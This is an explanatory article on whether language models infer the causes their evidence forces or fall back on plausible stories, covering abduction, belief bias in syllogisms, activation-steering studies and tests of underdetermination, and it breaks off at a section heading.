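# Whether language models infer the causes that evidence forces or only plausible stories

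## What it means for evidence to force a cause

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that is trained on very large amounts of text and writes replies to questions. People ask these models why things happened, such as why a pump failed, why a patient has a fever, or who took the money in a story. The reply usually reads well, but the model may have reached it in either of two ways. It may have worked out which explanation the evidence doesn't rule out, or it may have given the explanation that usually goes with facts of that kind. Both methods usually produce the same answer, so the reply alone doesn't show which one the model used. The answers differ when the evidence points away from the usual explanation. Researchers look for such cases in logic puzzles, detective fiction and what-if questions, and their tests draw on older philosophical work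 about how much evidence can establish.

### A missing document

Suppose a document disappears from an office one afternoon. Three employees, A, B and C, have cards that open the door. A has taken papers before, so an investigator who knows nothing else assigns a probability of 0.7 that A took the document, 0.2 that B did and 0.1 that C did. The investigator then reads the door log, which records one entry that afternoon, with B's card.

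If B took the document, a log like this is what one would expect; call its probability 0.95. If A or C took it, the log is odd but possible, because either might have borrowed B's card. Call that 0.02. Bayes' rule combines the two kinds of number. The probability of a hypothesis *h* after seeing evidence *e* is

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_i P(e \mid h_i)\,P(h_i)}$$

where P(h), the prior, is the probability before the evidence came in, and P(e | h), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The sum runs over all the hypotheses on the list.

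| Who took it | Prior | Likelihood of the log | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.190 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

So the probability that B is guilty rises from low to about 0.92. A was three and a half times as likely as B to be guilty beforehand, but the log is 47.5 times as likely if B is guilty as if A is, which more than offsets A's higher prior.

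Still, 0.92 is only a high probability. Evidence *forces* a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every hypothesis under consideration that fits all the evidence. If cards can be lent, the log also fits A or C having borrowed B's card. Who took the document is then *underdetermined*, because hypotheses that fit all the evidence give different answers. (How well models notice this has to be tested separately.) The evidence still forces the weaker conclusion that whoever took the document was carrying B's card. If the investigator can rule out lending, say because the door also checks a fingerprint, the 0.02 becomes zero and B's probability becomes 1. The priors no longer matter, and B could have started at one in a million. But if a cleaner with a metal key could have entered without leaving a trace in the log, B is again only a strong suspect. The log is the same in all these cases, and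 only the list of allowed hypotheses differs.

A is the *typical* culprit, the person usually responsible in cases like this. A story in which A steals B's card at lunch to settle an old score is *plausible* because it fits what people know about offices, whether or not anything in the log supports it. Someone who answers "A" has relied on what is typical instead of the log. The answer "B, for certain" names the right suspect but claims too much while lending is still possible. A test that scores only the name will catch the first mistake but not the second.

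### Two senses of "necessary cause"

"It must have been B" means that B follows from the evidence. Lawyers and philosophers also use "necessary cause" in another sense, to mean a *but-for cause*, an event without which the effect would not have occurred. The two senses are easy to confuse because both are called "necessary".

In the version of the case with the fingerprint reader, the evidence forces the conclusion that B took the document. If the manager was going to shred it that evening, it would have been gone by the next morning whatever B did. B's act was therefore not a but-for cause of its being gone the next morning, though it was a but-for cause of its being missing at four o'clock. Conversely, if there was no plan to shred the document and cards could be lent, A might have taken it using B's card. A's act would then be a but-for cause of the loss, but the evidence would not force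 the conclusion that A took it and would in fact point to B.

The but-for sense depends on a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened had something been different, and it has its own formal theory. The philosophy of explanation contains a related idea. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Lipton (2000) points out that many why-questions implicitly contrast what happened with something that did not, and that a good answer names a cause that "made the difference" between the two. Untreated syphilis may explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a form of partial paralysis, if Jones never had syphilis, but it cannot explain why Smith rather than Doe did if Doe also had untreated syphilis.

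### Deduction, induction and abduction

The standard vocabulary for what evidence supports goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), the American logician who founded pragmatism. Logicians before Peirce mostly divided arguments into necessary ones and probable ones. From about 1865 Peirce split the probable ones in two, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* shows how, with an urn of balls and three statements that change places:

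- *Deduction.* All the balls in this urn are red. These balls come from this urn. So these balls are red.
- *Induction.* These balls come from this urn. These balls are red. So all the balls in this urn are red.
- *Abduction.* All the balls in this urn are red. These balls are red. So these balls come from this urn.

If the premises of the deduction are true, its conclusion must be true. The induction generalises from a sample and may be wrong if the sample happens to be unrepresentative. The abduction is an educated guess about where the balls came from, and many other urns also contain red balls. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) reports Peirce's summary that deduction proves that something must be, induction shows that something actually is, and abduction suggests only that something may be.

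Abduction is inference from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them. In Peirce's later formulation, one notices a surprising fact, sees that it would be unsurprising if some hypothesis A were true, and concludes that "there is reason to suspect that A is true". The conclusion has to be this modest because the same fact can give reason to suspect contradictory hypotheses. *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén 2024) gives the example of a flame that dies in a vacuum. Lavoisier's theory that burning means combining with oxygen makes this unsurprising, but so does the older theory that a burning body gives off a substance called phlogiston, since a vacuum has no air to take the phlogiston up. On the usual reading, Peirce meant the pattern to describe how people come up with hypotheses worth testing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*,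 modern writers use the word for a later stage, when one judges how far a hypothesis deserves belief.

Even in that later use, abduction cannot by itself provide certainty. It has the form "if A, then B; B; therefore A", which is a fallacy if treated as deduction, because something other than A may have caused B. New information can also undermine an abductive conclusion even when everything already known remains true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives an example in which Tim and Harry have had a row that ended their friendship, and someone sees them jogging together. The natural conclusion is that they have made up. That conclusion no longer follows once the observer learns that they are former business partners who still have money matters to settle. A deductive conclusion, by contrast, still follows when more premises are added.

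### The best explanation

In 1965 the philosopher Gilbert Harman proposed a stronger rule, which he called *inference to the best explanation*. One compares the hypotheses that would explain the evidence and infers that the one that explains it best is true. Harman thought "best" would depend on considerations such as which hypothesis is simpler, explains more or is less ad hoc, but he acknowledged that he had not settled their exact nature. Comparing hypotheses at least gives a way to choose between oxygen and phlogiston, which Peirce's pattern did not.

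Lipton distinguishes two senses of the "best" explanation: the *likeliest*, which is most probably true, and the *loveliest*, which would give the most understanding if it were true. For example, saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power" is very likely right but explains almost nothing. Lipton held that the rule of inferring the best explanation is interesting only if "best" means loveliest, because telling scientists to infer the likeliest hypothesis doesn't tell them how to identify it. The substantial claim is that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. Lipton thought they often do so with reason, since hypotheses that cover many facts precisely also tend to be well supported.

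In the office example, the account that explains more is less probable. "A, still angry about the reprimand, lifted B's card at lunch so that B would take the blame" explains the motive, the timing and the log, while "B took it" gives no motive. But the first account includes the claim that A took the document, which has a probability of 0.07, and each added detail can only lower the probability of the whole. Woodward (2024) makes the general point in a footnote to *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry* that a strictly more informative hypothesis always has the lower probability. This principle applies only when one account is the other with details added, so it can't rank two rivals when neither contains the other.

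Woodward's larger complaint is that loveliness is not evidence at all. It would be very useful if a handful of genes predicted schizophrenia, but nobody takes that as a reason to think they do. By the same reasoning, the satisfaction a hypothesis would bring if true doesn't count in favour of its truth. Psychological findings on this are mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on abduction cites experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which people grossly overrated the probability of simple explanations in some situations, and others by Igor Douven and Jonah Schupbach in which participants who gave explanatory quality more weight tended to be more accurate. A taste for good explanations seems to help in some settings and mislead in others, so it is a poor substitute for checking the log.

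### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen raised a further difficulty in 1989 that has shaped the debate since. People can only choose among the explanations they have thought of. If the true explanation is not among them, even a good choice is only "the best of a bad lot".

Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, sets out the argument as two premises. Scientists can reliably rank the theories they have come up with, so the truth will probably come first if it is on the list. But they have no reason to suppose that it is on the list. It follows that they never have good reason to believe the top-ranked theory. Lipton compares such belief to believing that Jones will win the Olympics when all one knows is that Jones is the fastest miler in Britain. According to *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), a reply that van Fraassen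 co-wrote, van Fraassen needs to show only that the best theory *may well* come from a bad lot, not that it usually does, because the inference is compelling only if the truth is more likely to be on the list than off it.

Lipton replies that scientists don't need a complete list of rivals. They can compare a theory with its own denial, since one of the two must be true, and if they can rank theories reliably, they can rank those two. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, answers with the example of a burglary. You come home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. "Someone broke in" explains all of it and its denial explains none of it, so the first wins. But by the same reasoning, *any* story that would account for the mess beats its own denial, so the comparison doesn't test these stories. This objection seems right, and it defeats the reply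 as a defence of Harman's original rule.

The same problem appears in the probabilities for the office example. Suppose the investigator sets aside a tenth of the prior for "none of A, B or C" and shrinks the other three in proportion. This makes the list formally complete, but Bayes' rule now requires the probability of the log given this fourth hypothesis. Nobody can supply that number, because "none of them" covers cleaners, burglars, and a document that slid behind a cabinet during B's innocent visit. B's posterior probability depends on it, falling from 0.91 if the likelihood is 0.02 to 0.61 if it is 0.95.

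Most defenders have therefore changed the rule. Alan Musgrave and Lipton permit the inference only when the best explanation is also good enough in its own right, though there is no settled standard for "good enough". Theo Kuipers proposed instead that we conclude only that the best hypothesis on the list is closer to the truth than the others on it. Either version would let the investigator say that B's guilt explains the log better than A's or C's does, but Kuipers's version would not let the investigator conclude from this that B is guilty.

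### Ruling out every rival

A different way out is to stop ranking and start eliminating. Sherlock Holmes's maxim was that once one has eliminated the impossible, "whatever remains, however improbable, must be the truth". Lipton denied that Holmes was deducing anything, because someone other than Moriarty might always have left the fingerprints. Bird, in *Eliminative Abduction*, thinks Holmes could be right, and spells out the argument that would make him so:

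1. The fact in question has an explanation.
2. These hypotheses are the only ones that could explain it.
3. The evidence has falsified all of them but one.

Therefore the remaining candidate explains it. This deduction is valid regardless of how simple, typical or satisfying that explanation is. All the uncertainty is in the premises, and in the office example each of them could fail separately. Perhaps nobody took the document and someone threw it out with the newspapers, or the list omits the cleaner, or the fingerprint reader was broken.

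Bird's main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who worked in the Vienna General Hospital in the 1840s. Women died of childbed fever far more often in the maternity division where medical students examined the patients than in the one where midwives did. Between 1841 and 1846 the rates were 9.92 and 3.88 per cent. Overcrowding could not explain the difference, because the safer division was more crowded, and neither could the weather, which was the same for both. Some suspected that the priest might frighten the patients when he walked through the ward to reach the dying. Semmelweis had the priest take another route, and then had the women deliver on their sides, as they did in the midwives' division, but the deaths continued after each change. Then he made the students wash their hands in chlorinated water. From 1847 to 1858 the rates were 3.57 and 3.05 per cent.

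According to Bird, this evidence forced only the conclusion that something on the students' hands, which washing removed, made the difference between the two divisions. Semmelweis went further and held that it was matter from corpses, carried over from the autopsy room, and that decaying matter of this kind caused every case of childbed fever. The evidence made the part about corpses plausible but did not establish it, and that part was strictly false. Semmelweis did not separate the conclusion his data forced from the plausible story he drew from the same data, and Bird suspects that this is one reason his colleagues rejected both.

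One can still quibble with the eliminations. The philosopher Alex Broadbent has pointed out that the priest's effect might have been delayed, or that the priest's sudden absence might have alarmed the patients as much as his visits had. These hypotheses fit the data but are very poor explanations. If that is why they are rejected, elimination relies on the judgments of explanatory quality it was supposed to avoid. Woodward, who calls elimination "inference to the only explanation", holds that explanatory considerations tell people which rivals to consider, and that rivals are then rejected only when further evidence shows they are false.

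The second premise, that the list of possible causes is complete, is the most difficult. In Bird's other case, the search for the cause of AIDS, elimination narrowed the list but didn't quite establish the cause. By 1982 haemophiliacs and recipients of blood transfusions, one of them a baby, had developed the disease, which ruled out explanations based on drug use or sexual habits. The haemophiliacs had taken a clotting agent that was filtered during manufacture, which removes bacteria. A virus seemed to be the only cause left because hardly anyone was yet considering prions, infectious proteins that would also have passed through the filter. Only the isolation of the virus in 1983 settled the question. UC Irvine's *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026), the abstract of a talk, states that a number of influential eliminative arguments have failed because of alternatives that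 their proponents could not have foreseen.

Bird responds that knowledge does not require ruling out everything conceivable. Normally an investigator need only have considered the explanations that could easily have been true. Just before the 2008 American election, for example, McCain or Obama could easily have won, but Ralph Nader could not. This standard is sensible for hospitals and offices, but it means that an investigator can be in a position to know the cause without being able to prove that the list included every explanation that needed considering. Puzzles avoid this difficulty because the writer stipulates the possibilities, for example that one of three people did it and that nobody lends cards. There is then a fact about what the evidence forces, which a reader or a machine can get right or wrong.

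### How language models come to write explanations

A language model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a very large number of passages. It assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training adjusts it slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers then train it further to give people useful answers. The model writes an answer by picking a token from its probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Researchers found in 2022 that just adding "let's think step by step" to a question made models more accurate on problems with several steps. Developers train a *reasoning model* to write long reasoning before answering, typically by rewarding it when its final answer is correct. When answers are free-form and can't be scored with an answer key,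 experimenters often use a *model judge*, a second language model that compares each answer with a reference solution or a list of criteria.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, conclude from how language models work that they perform no abduction at all. On this view, a model has learned how people write explanations and reproduces the form, offering candidate explanations that it cannot check against the world. The description of the training is accurate, but it is less clear that the conclusion follows, because predicting the next word of a carefully reasoned text may require some of the reasoning. If a story has set out the suspects, the cards and the log, and breaks off at "so the document was taken by", a system that can infer from the log that B took the document will predict the next word better than one that knows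 only what people like A usually do. Training on prediction rewards both inferring from the evidence and relying on what people usually do, although the two give different answers in the office case.

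## Telling valid conclusions from believable ones

A syllogism is about the simplest puzzle in which the writer stipulates the possibilities. It has two premises and a conclusion, which between them relate three categories, such as robins, birds and things with feathers. It is *valid* if the conclusion is true in every situation in which both premises are true. If the premises are the evidence, a valid conclusion is one that the evidence forces. Whether anyone would believe the conclusion is a separate question, so experimenters can vary validity and believability independently. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example of each combination:

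| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

The two invalid arguments have the same form. Mice need oxygen but aren't insects, and roses could likewise need water without being flowers. Roses are flowers, but these premises don't prove it. Someone who judged each argument only by whether its conclusion was true would be right about the robins and the mice, and wrong about the whales and the roses.

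### How students did in 1983

In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked 24 undergraduates to assume that everything in a short prose passage was true and judge whether a conclusion followed from it. In one passage, no highly trained dogs are vicious and some police dogs are vicious. It follows that some police dogs are not highly trained, although that conclusion sounds false. Another conclusion, that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs, sounds true but doesn't follow.

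The students accepted 92 per cent of the valid conclusions that were believable and 46 per cent of those that were not. For invalid conclusions, the figures were 92 and 8 per cent. Validity therefore made no difference to how often they accepted believable conclusions. In a later experiment, 32 other students were told to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically from the passage. They still accepted 67 per cent of the invalid but believable conclusions.

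Believability thus mattered more when the argument was invalid. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, describe one explanation, "selective scrutiny", in which people check the logic only if they dislike the conclusion. Evans and colleagues discuss another, that people misunderstand what it takes for a conclusion to follow. The passage about dogs doesn't contradict the claim that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs, and a student may think that is enough for the claim to follow. The student would then be treating an underdetermined conclusion as if the evidence had forced it.

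Some of the students thought aloud. When a valid argument had an unbelievable conclusion, those who mentioned only the conclusion followed their beliefs and rejected the argument 70 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for those who started from the premises. Evans and colleagues also thought that some of what the students said was rationalisation of answers they had already chosen based on belief. Both observations have counterparts in language models' chains of thought.

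### The content effect in ten models

Psychologists use the term *content effect* when a conclusion's believability affects judgments of whether it follows. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) measured this effect in ten openly available models from the Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

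The researchers built 1,280 syllogisms that cover all 64 possible pairs of premise types, using ten sets of nested terms such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half of the conclusions are true in the real world ("Some dogs are canines") and half are false ("Some dogs are cats"). About 42 per cent of the syllogisms are valid. The researchers held back 30 per cent for testing and asked each model whether the arguments were valid, once with a one-word answer and once with a chain of thought before the answer.

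Write *A* for accuracy, *v* for valid or invalid (+ or −) and *p* for plausible or implausible. The content effect is

$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(A_{v^+p^+} - A_{v^+p^-}\big) + \big(A_{v^-p^-} - A_{v^-p^+}\big)\Big]$$

The first bracket measures how much a plausible conclusion helps the model recognise valid arguments, and the second measures how much an implausible conclusion helps it recognise invalid ones. A model that judged purely by plausibility would score 1, and one that ignored plausibility would score 0. A model that called everything invalid would also score 0, because each bracket only compares arguments that are all valid or all invalid.

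Without a chain of thought, Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged all the valid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 60.92 per cent of those with implausible ones, a gap of 39.08 points. It correctly judged 67.50 per cent of the invalid arguments with plausible conclusions and 98.04 per cent of those with implausible ones, a gap of 30.54 points. The average gap is 34.81 points, so CE is 0.348. A chain of thought reduced this to 0.096, and reduced Qwen3-14B's CE from 0.213 to 0.014 (0.017 in the appendix). Across all ten models, CE ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 without a chain of thought and from −0.006 to 0.147 with one. Only Qwen3-32B, which had the smallest effect without a chain of thought, did not improve.

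Applying the formula to the 1983 students, with acceptance rates turned into accuracies, gives a rough comparison with some of the models when they answered in one word:

| | Gap on valid arguments (points) | Gap on invalid arguments (points) | CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first experiment | 46 | 84 | 0.65 |
| Students, second experiment | 24 | 53 | 0.39 |
| Students, third experiment | 38 | 61 | 0.50 |
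| Qwen2.5-7B | 71 | 12 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60 | 12 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 39 | 31 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36 | 6 | 0.21 |
| Gemma3-27B | 24 | 12 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 | 6 | 0.06 |

The totals overlap, but believability mostly led the students to accept invalid conclusions and the models to reject valid ones. In nine of the ten models, believability made more difference on valid arguments than on invalid ones, and in the tenth, Qwen3-32B, it made an equal difference on both. Some of the contrast between students and models may come from the materials, since people rated the "unbelievable" conclusions in the 1983 study as only mildly unbelievable, whereas the models saw plainly false ones such as "Some dogs are cats."

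### Validity and plausibility inside the model

A model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its *activations*, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Bertolazzi and colleagues looked at the last token before the answer. At each layer, they averaged the activations for all the arguments a model had called valid and subtracted the average for those it had called invalid. The result is a direction that runs from "invalid" to "valid". They sorted the arguments by the model's own answers, right or wrong, to learn what the model treated as valid. They then asked the models whether single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", were true, and computed a plausibility direction from the answers in the same way.

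To test whether these directions affect the model's answers, they used *steering*: they added the validity direction to the activations when the model was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was about to answer "valid". Steering in early layers changed almost no answers, but in some late layers it reversed nearly all of them. Steering with the plausibility direction worked equally well on judgments of truth.

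The directions for validity and plausibility were similar. *Cosine similarity* is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In the layers where steering worked, the average similarity between validity and plausibility was roughly 0.5 to 0.64 in the two main models. At a cosine of 0.6, moving one unit towards validity also moves 0.6 units towards plausibility. Any two yes-or-no tasks might share something, so the researchers repeated the procedure for two other judgments: whether one term is broader than another, using the same vocabulary, and whether a request is harmful. Similarity to validity was only 0.10 to 0.13 for the first and −0.12 to −0.17 for the second.

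If the model's judgments use this shared part, steering with one direction should affect the other judgment, and it did. Adding the plausibility direction while a model assessed an argument switched its answer from "invalid" to "valid", and adding the validity direction made it judge false statements "true". Every model except Qwen3-4B had at least one late layer where steering reversed more than three quarters of the answers.

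The similarity also predicted behaviour. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, CE was about 0.056 higher for each 0.1 increase in similarity, and 0.188 higher without chain of thought. The first estimate is imprecise (the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.01 to 0.10), and the 57 points come from only ten models.

Finally, the researchers tried to remove the bias. They took the average activations over all the validity questions, subtracted the average over all the plausibility questions, multiplied the result by 1.5 and added it to the activations at one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this reduced CE from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.62 to 82.21 per cent. The model favoured believable conclusions much less, but made nearly as many mistakes as before. In Qwen3-14B, CE fell from 0.213 to 0.043 and accuracy reportedly rose from 86.54 to 96.70 per cent. The latter figure may be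 a copying error, because it is identical to the one given for the same model with a chain of thought. The researchers chose the layer by its results, so these figures are best cases.

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) steered smaller models from biased answers towards correct ones. A fixed adjustment to the models' activations had no effect on two of the eight models when they were given no worked examples, but an adjustment that varied with the input improved accuracy by up to 15 points. Using their own syllogisms and measure, they found a content effect of only about 0.05 in Qwen2.5-7B before steering, compared with the 0.418 that Bertolazzi and colleagues found, so the size of these effects depends heavily on the test.

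Directions computed from a model's answers should be interpreted with caution. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, steered a small Llama model that couldn't recognise contradictions, and its accuracy on those problems rose to 100 per cent. But when they applied the same steering to problems the model already solved, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent, because the steering pushed it towards answering "contradiction". The validity and plausibility directions might likewise share only a tendency to answer "yes, correct". The harmlessness control makes a general signal of approval unlikely, but an unrelated task with "correct" and "incorrect" as its answers, such as spelling, would have been a closer control.

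### Why written reasoning helps

A chain of thought greatly reduced the content effect, but the directions stayed about as similar as before (the difference was not significant, p = 0.625), and steering with plausibility still changed validity judgments. Bertolazzi and colleagues do not explain this. They examined only the last token before the answer and suggest following the representations through the written steps.

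They also observed that without a chain of thought, many arguments lie close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid" in the late layers, while with one, arguments form tight groups far from it. The same small shift due to plausibility would then move many arguments across the boundary when there is no chain of thought, but few when there is one. This may reconcile the two findings, though it is still a guess.

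They also don't show why the directions are similar. They conjecture that the similarity comes from the training text, where valid arguments usually have true premises, so a model sees few like the one about walking whales. This is plausible, but testing it would require training models on text with different proportions of such arguments.

Written reasoning doesn't always help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes chains of thought in which a model takes apparently logical steps but ends up defending the plausible answer, much as some of the students did. Written reasoning may not reduce other biases at all. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with matched ordinary models in four families, on 30 problems designed to trigger biases such as anchoring, and found no evidence that the reasoning models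 were less biased.

### Stronger models

The content effect nearly disappears in what seem to be the strongest models tested on syllogisms. Poddar and colleagues gave 14 models 160 syllogisms, half with nonsense words such as "blargs" in place of real categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 100.0 per cent of the time when logic and belief agreed and 98.6 per cent when they conflicted. Three other models also had gaps below two points, while Llama 3.2 3B had a gap of 46.9 points.

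The large gaps don't necessarily show that belief sways a model's answers. Poddar and colleagues count nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so most of the cases in which logic and belief "agree" are invalid arguments. Based on their totals, a program that always answered "incorrect" would score 78 per cent when the two agree and 26 per cent when they conflict, a gap of 52 points with no sensitivity to belief. Llama 3.2 3B recognised only 16 per cent of valid arguments, so its gap may come mostly from a tendency to answer "incorrect". Gemini's result doesn't have this problem, because it was almost always right.

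There appear to be no published comparable results for the strongest models of 2026, and related evidence is mixed. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the biased errors that earlier models made on classic psychological tests. But *DERELAB* (2026) found that most models, including GPT-5.1, showed confirmation bias when new evidence went against their earlier conclusions. Extended thinking suppressed this bias in Qwen3-32B.

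Where only validity matters, software can avoid the problem. SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, set a 2026 task on judging validity regardless of plausibility. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts the form of each syllogism and looks it up in a list of the 24 valid forms. The system achieved a perfect combined score. Because the list contains no subject matter, believability can affect the answer only by distorting the extraction. Few explanations outside logic exercises have a form that can be looked up this way.

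### Abductive syllogisms

The invalid argument about roses has the same form as the abduction about the urn, which infers that some balls came from an urn of red balls because they are red. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) used this correspondence to test whether believability also affects abduction. A typical problem gives the rule that all people who had a fun time are smiling and the observation that these people are smiling. The model must choose between the hypothesis that they had a fun time, its negation, and "neither is a good explanation".

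The rule agrees with common sense in some problems and conflicts with it in others, as with the rule that everything made in the sweet restaurant is spicy. Without worked examples, GPT-4 correctly answered 47 per cent of the first kind and 35 per cent of the second. Llama-3-70B scored 45 and 32 per cent. So believability affected abduction as well, at least in these models, which are several generations old and were limited to ten tokens per answer.

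GPT-4 never chose "neither" in the half of the 216 problems where it was the right answer. The design suggests that it may have confused what follows from the evidence with what would explain it, which is a different mistake from making up a story. In each of these problems, one of the options counted as wrong is a valid deduction from the rule and the observation. For example, if the rule is reversed to say that all people who are smiling had a fun time, and these people are smiling, it *follows* that they had a fun time. The answer key gives "neither" because the reversed rule does not make the smiling a consequence of the fun. With eight worked examples, Llama-3-70B got 63 per cent of these problems right.

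### When believability is a reasonable guide

Abe and colleagues suggest that it may be unfair to criticise models for belief bias, because they learn from everyday language, and everyday reasoning is not purely deductive. They have a point, since outside a logic exercise nobody guarantees the premises, and a valid argument with an implausible conclusion can be a reason to doubt them. A conclusion that follows from two premises must be at least as probable as both premises being true. Someone who gives "whales walk" a probability of 0.001 can therefore give the two premises together a probability of at most 0.001, and since whales are certainly mammals, that person must reject "all mammals walk". Rejecting the conclusion is then correct as a judgment about whales.

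This defence fits the models better than the students. It explains why someone might reject a valid argument with a false conclusion, since at least one premise must then be false, and most of the models' bias is on arguments of this kind. It doesn't explain why anyone would say that "roses are flowers" *follows* from the fact that roses need water, or why Qwen2.5-32B shows a 31-point gap on invalid arguments. The question in these tests was also explicitly whether the conclusion followed from the premises, and plausibility had little effect on most of the models' answers when they used a chain of thought.

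Even when premises are uncertain, believability should count only once, in the prior. In the office case, the log lowers the probability that A is guilty from 0.7 to 0.07. Suppose an investigator finds A's guilt so believable that the log no longer seems odd, and raises the probability of the log if A is guilty from 0.02 to 0.2. This counts believability twice, and the same log now lowers A's probability only to 0.42.

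## Recognizing when the evidence fits several causes

In a syllogism test, the model receives a conclusion and judges whether it follows. People who ask why something happened usually don't provide a conclusion, so the model has to work out the answer and judge whether the evidence settles the question, and sometimes the correct reply is that it doesn't.

### The hypotheses that survive

Write *H* for the hypotheses under consideration and *E* for the evidence. The *survivors* are the hypotheses that fit all the evidence:

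$$V(E) = \{h \in H : h \text{ fits } E\}$$

The evidence forces an answer if every explanation that fits the evidence implies that answer. If two of these explanations imply different answers, the question is underdetermined. Finding one such pair is enough to show this, but showing that an answer is forced requires checking that none of the explanations disagrees with it.

In the office example with cards that can be lent, the surviving hypotheses agree about whose card opened the door but disagree about who took the document, so the log is enough to answer only the first question. Xu and Guan (2026) prove in *SILICA* that when surviving hypotheses disagree about the answer, no method that sees only the hypotheses, the evidence and the question can guarantee the right one, because it would receive the same information whichever hypothesis was true.

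Being underdetermined is different from being uncertain. In the office example, the evidence leaves the question open even though B is very probably guilty. Someone halfway through a long multiplication may be unsure of the product, even though the numbers completely determine it. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) points out that a model may put most of its probability on one answer because the evidence supports it, or because training happened to settle on one of several answers that the data left open.

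Their remedy is to train several variants of a model and compare them. The system commits to an answer only if every variant gives it a higher probability than any variant gives any alternative. Otherwise it returns every answer it could not rule out. On multiple-choice questions it committed 73 to 91 per cent of the time, and 89 to 98 per cent of those answers were right. When the accompanying text was corrupted, it committed less often, falling from 87–92 to 65–71 per cent. This method comes closer than a single probability does to checking which causes the evidence leaves open, but it still compares variants of a model, not hypotheses. If every variant had learned in training that people like A steal documents, they might all favour A even if the log did not rule out other suspects.

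A general readiness to refuse is different from recognizing that the evidence fits several causes. An investigator who answers "I can't tell" to every question is right about who took the document, which the evidence leaves open, but wrong about whose card opened the door, which the evidence settles. To detect this, an experimenter needs both kinds of question, and they must look alike.

### From 256 languages to 16

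Xu and Guan built such a test out of small invented languages. Each language has eight features with two settings apiece, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible languages. Four features concern grammar, such as whether a sentence begins with its subject or its verb. The other four concern vocabulary: two words share two meanings, and the setting determines which word has which meaning. In the item that Xu and Guan work through, the words are these:

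| Words | Meanings if not swapped | Meanings if swapped |
|---|---|---|
| helu, vuga | fox, owl | owl, fox |
| kuri, reze | dog, bear | bear, dog |
| levu, bati | see, help | help, see |
| pudo, gisu | red, blue | blue, red |

The prompt also contains a logical rule that excludes half of the languages, leaving 128, because it always fixes one feature that could have had two settings. The rule simplifies to two cases. If the dog/bear pair is swapped, and the see/help and red/blue pairs are either both swapped or both not, then the fox/owl pair must have the same setting as the see/help pair, and word order is free. In every other case, the rule fixes the word order and leaves the fox/owl pair free.

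Three dictionary entries then narrow the list:

1. *Pudo* means red, so the red/blue pair is not swapped. 64 languages remain.
2. *Levu* means see, so the see/help pair is not swapped. 32 remain.
3. *Reze* means dog, so the dog/bear pair is swapped. 16 remain.

These entries meet the rule's condition, so the fox/owl pair must match the see/help pair, which is not swapped. *Helu* therefore means fox in all 16 surviving languages. The rule does not constrain word order in this case, and eight of the languages put the subject first while eight put the verb first. A model should therefore answer "fox" when asked what *helu* means and abstain when asked about word order.

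The program that generated the item had picked a true language in which the subject comes first. A model that replied "subject first" would be right about this hidden language but get no credit, because the prompt supports "verb first" equally well.

Changing one entry reverses both results. If *levu* meant help, the see/help pair would be swapped and the red/blue pair would not. There would still be 16 survivors, but the rule's condition would fail, so the verb would come first in all of them and *helu* could mean either fox or owl.

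### Two questions about the same evidence

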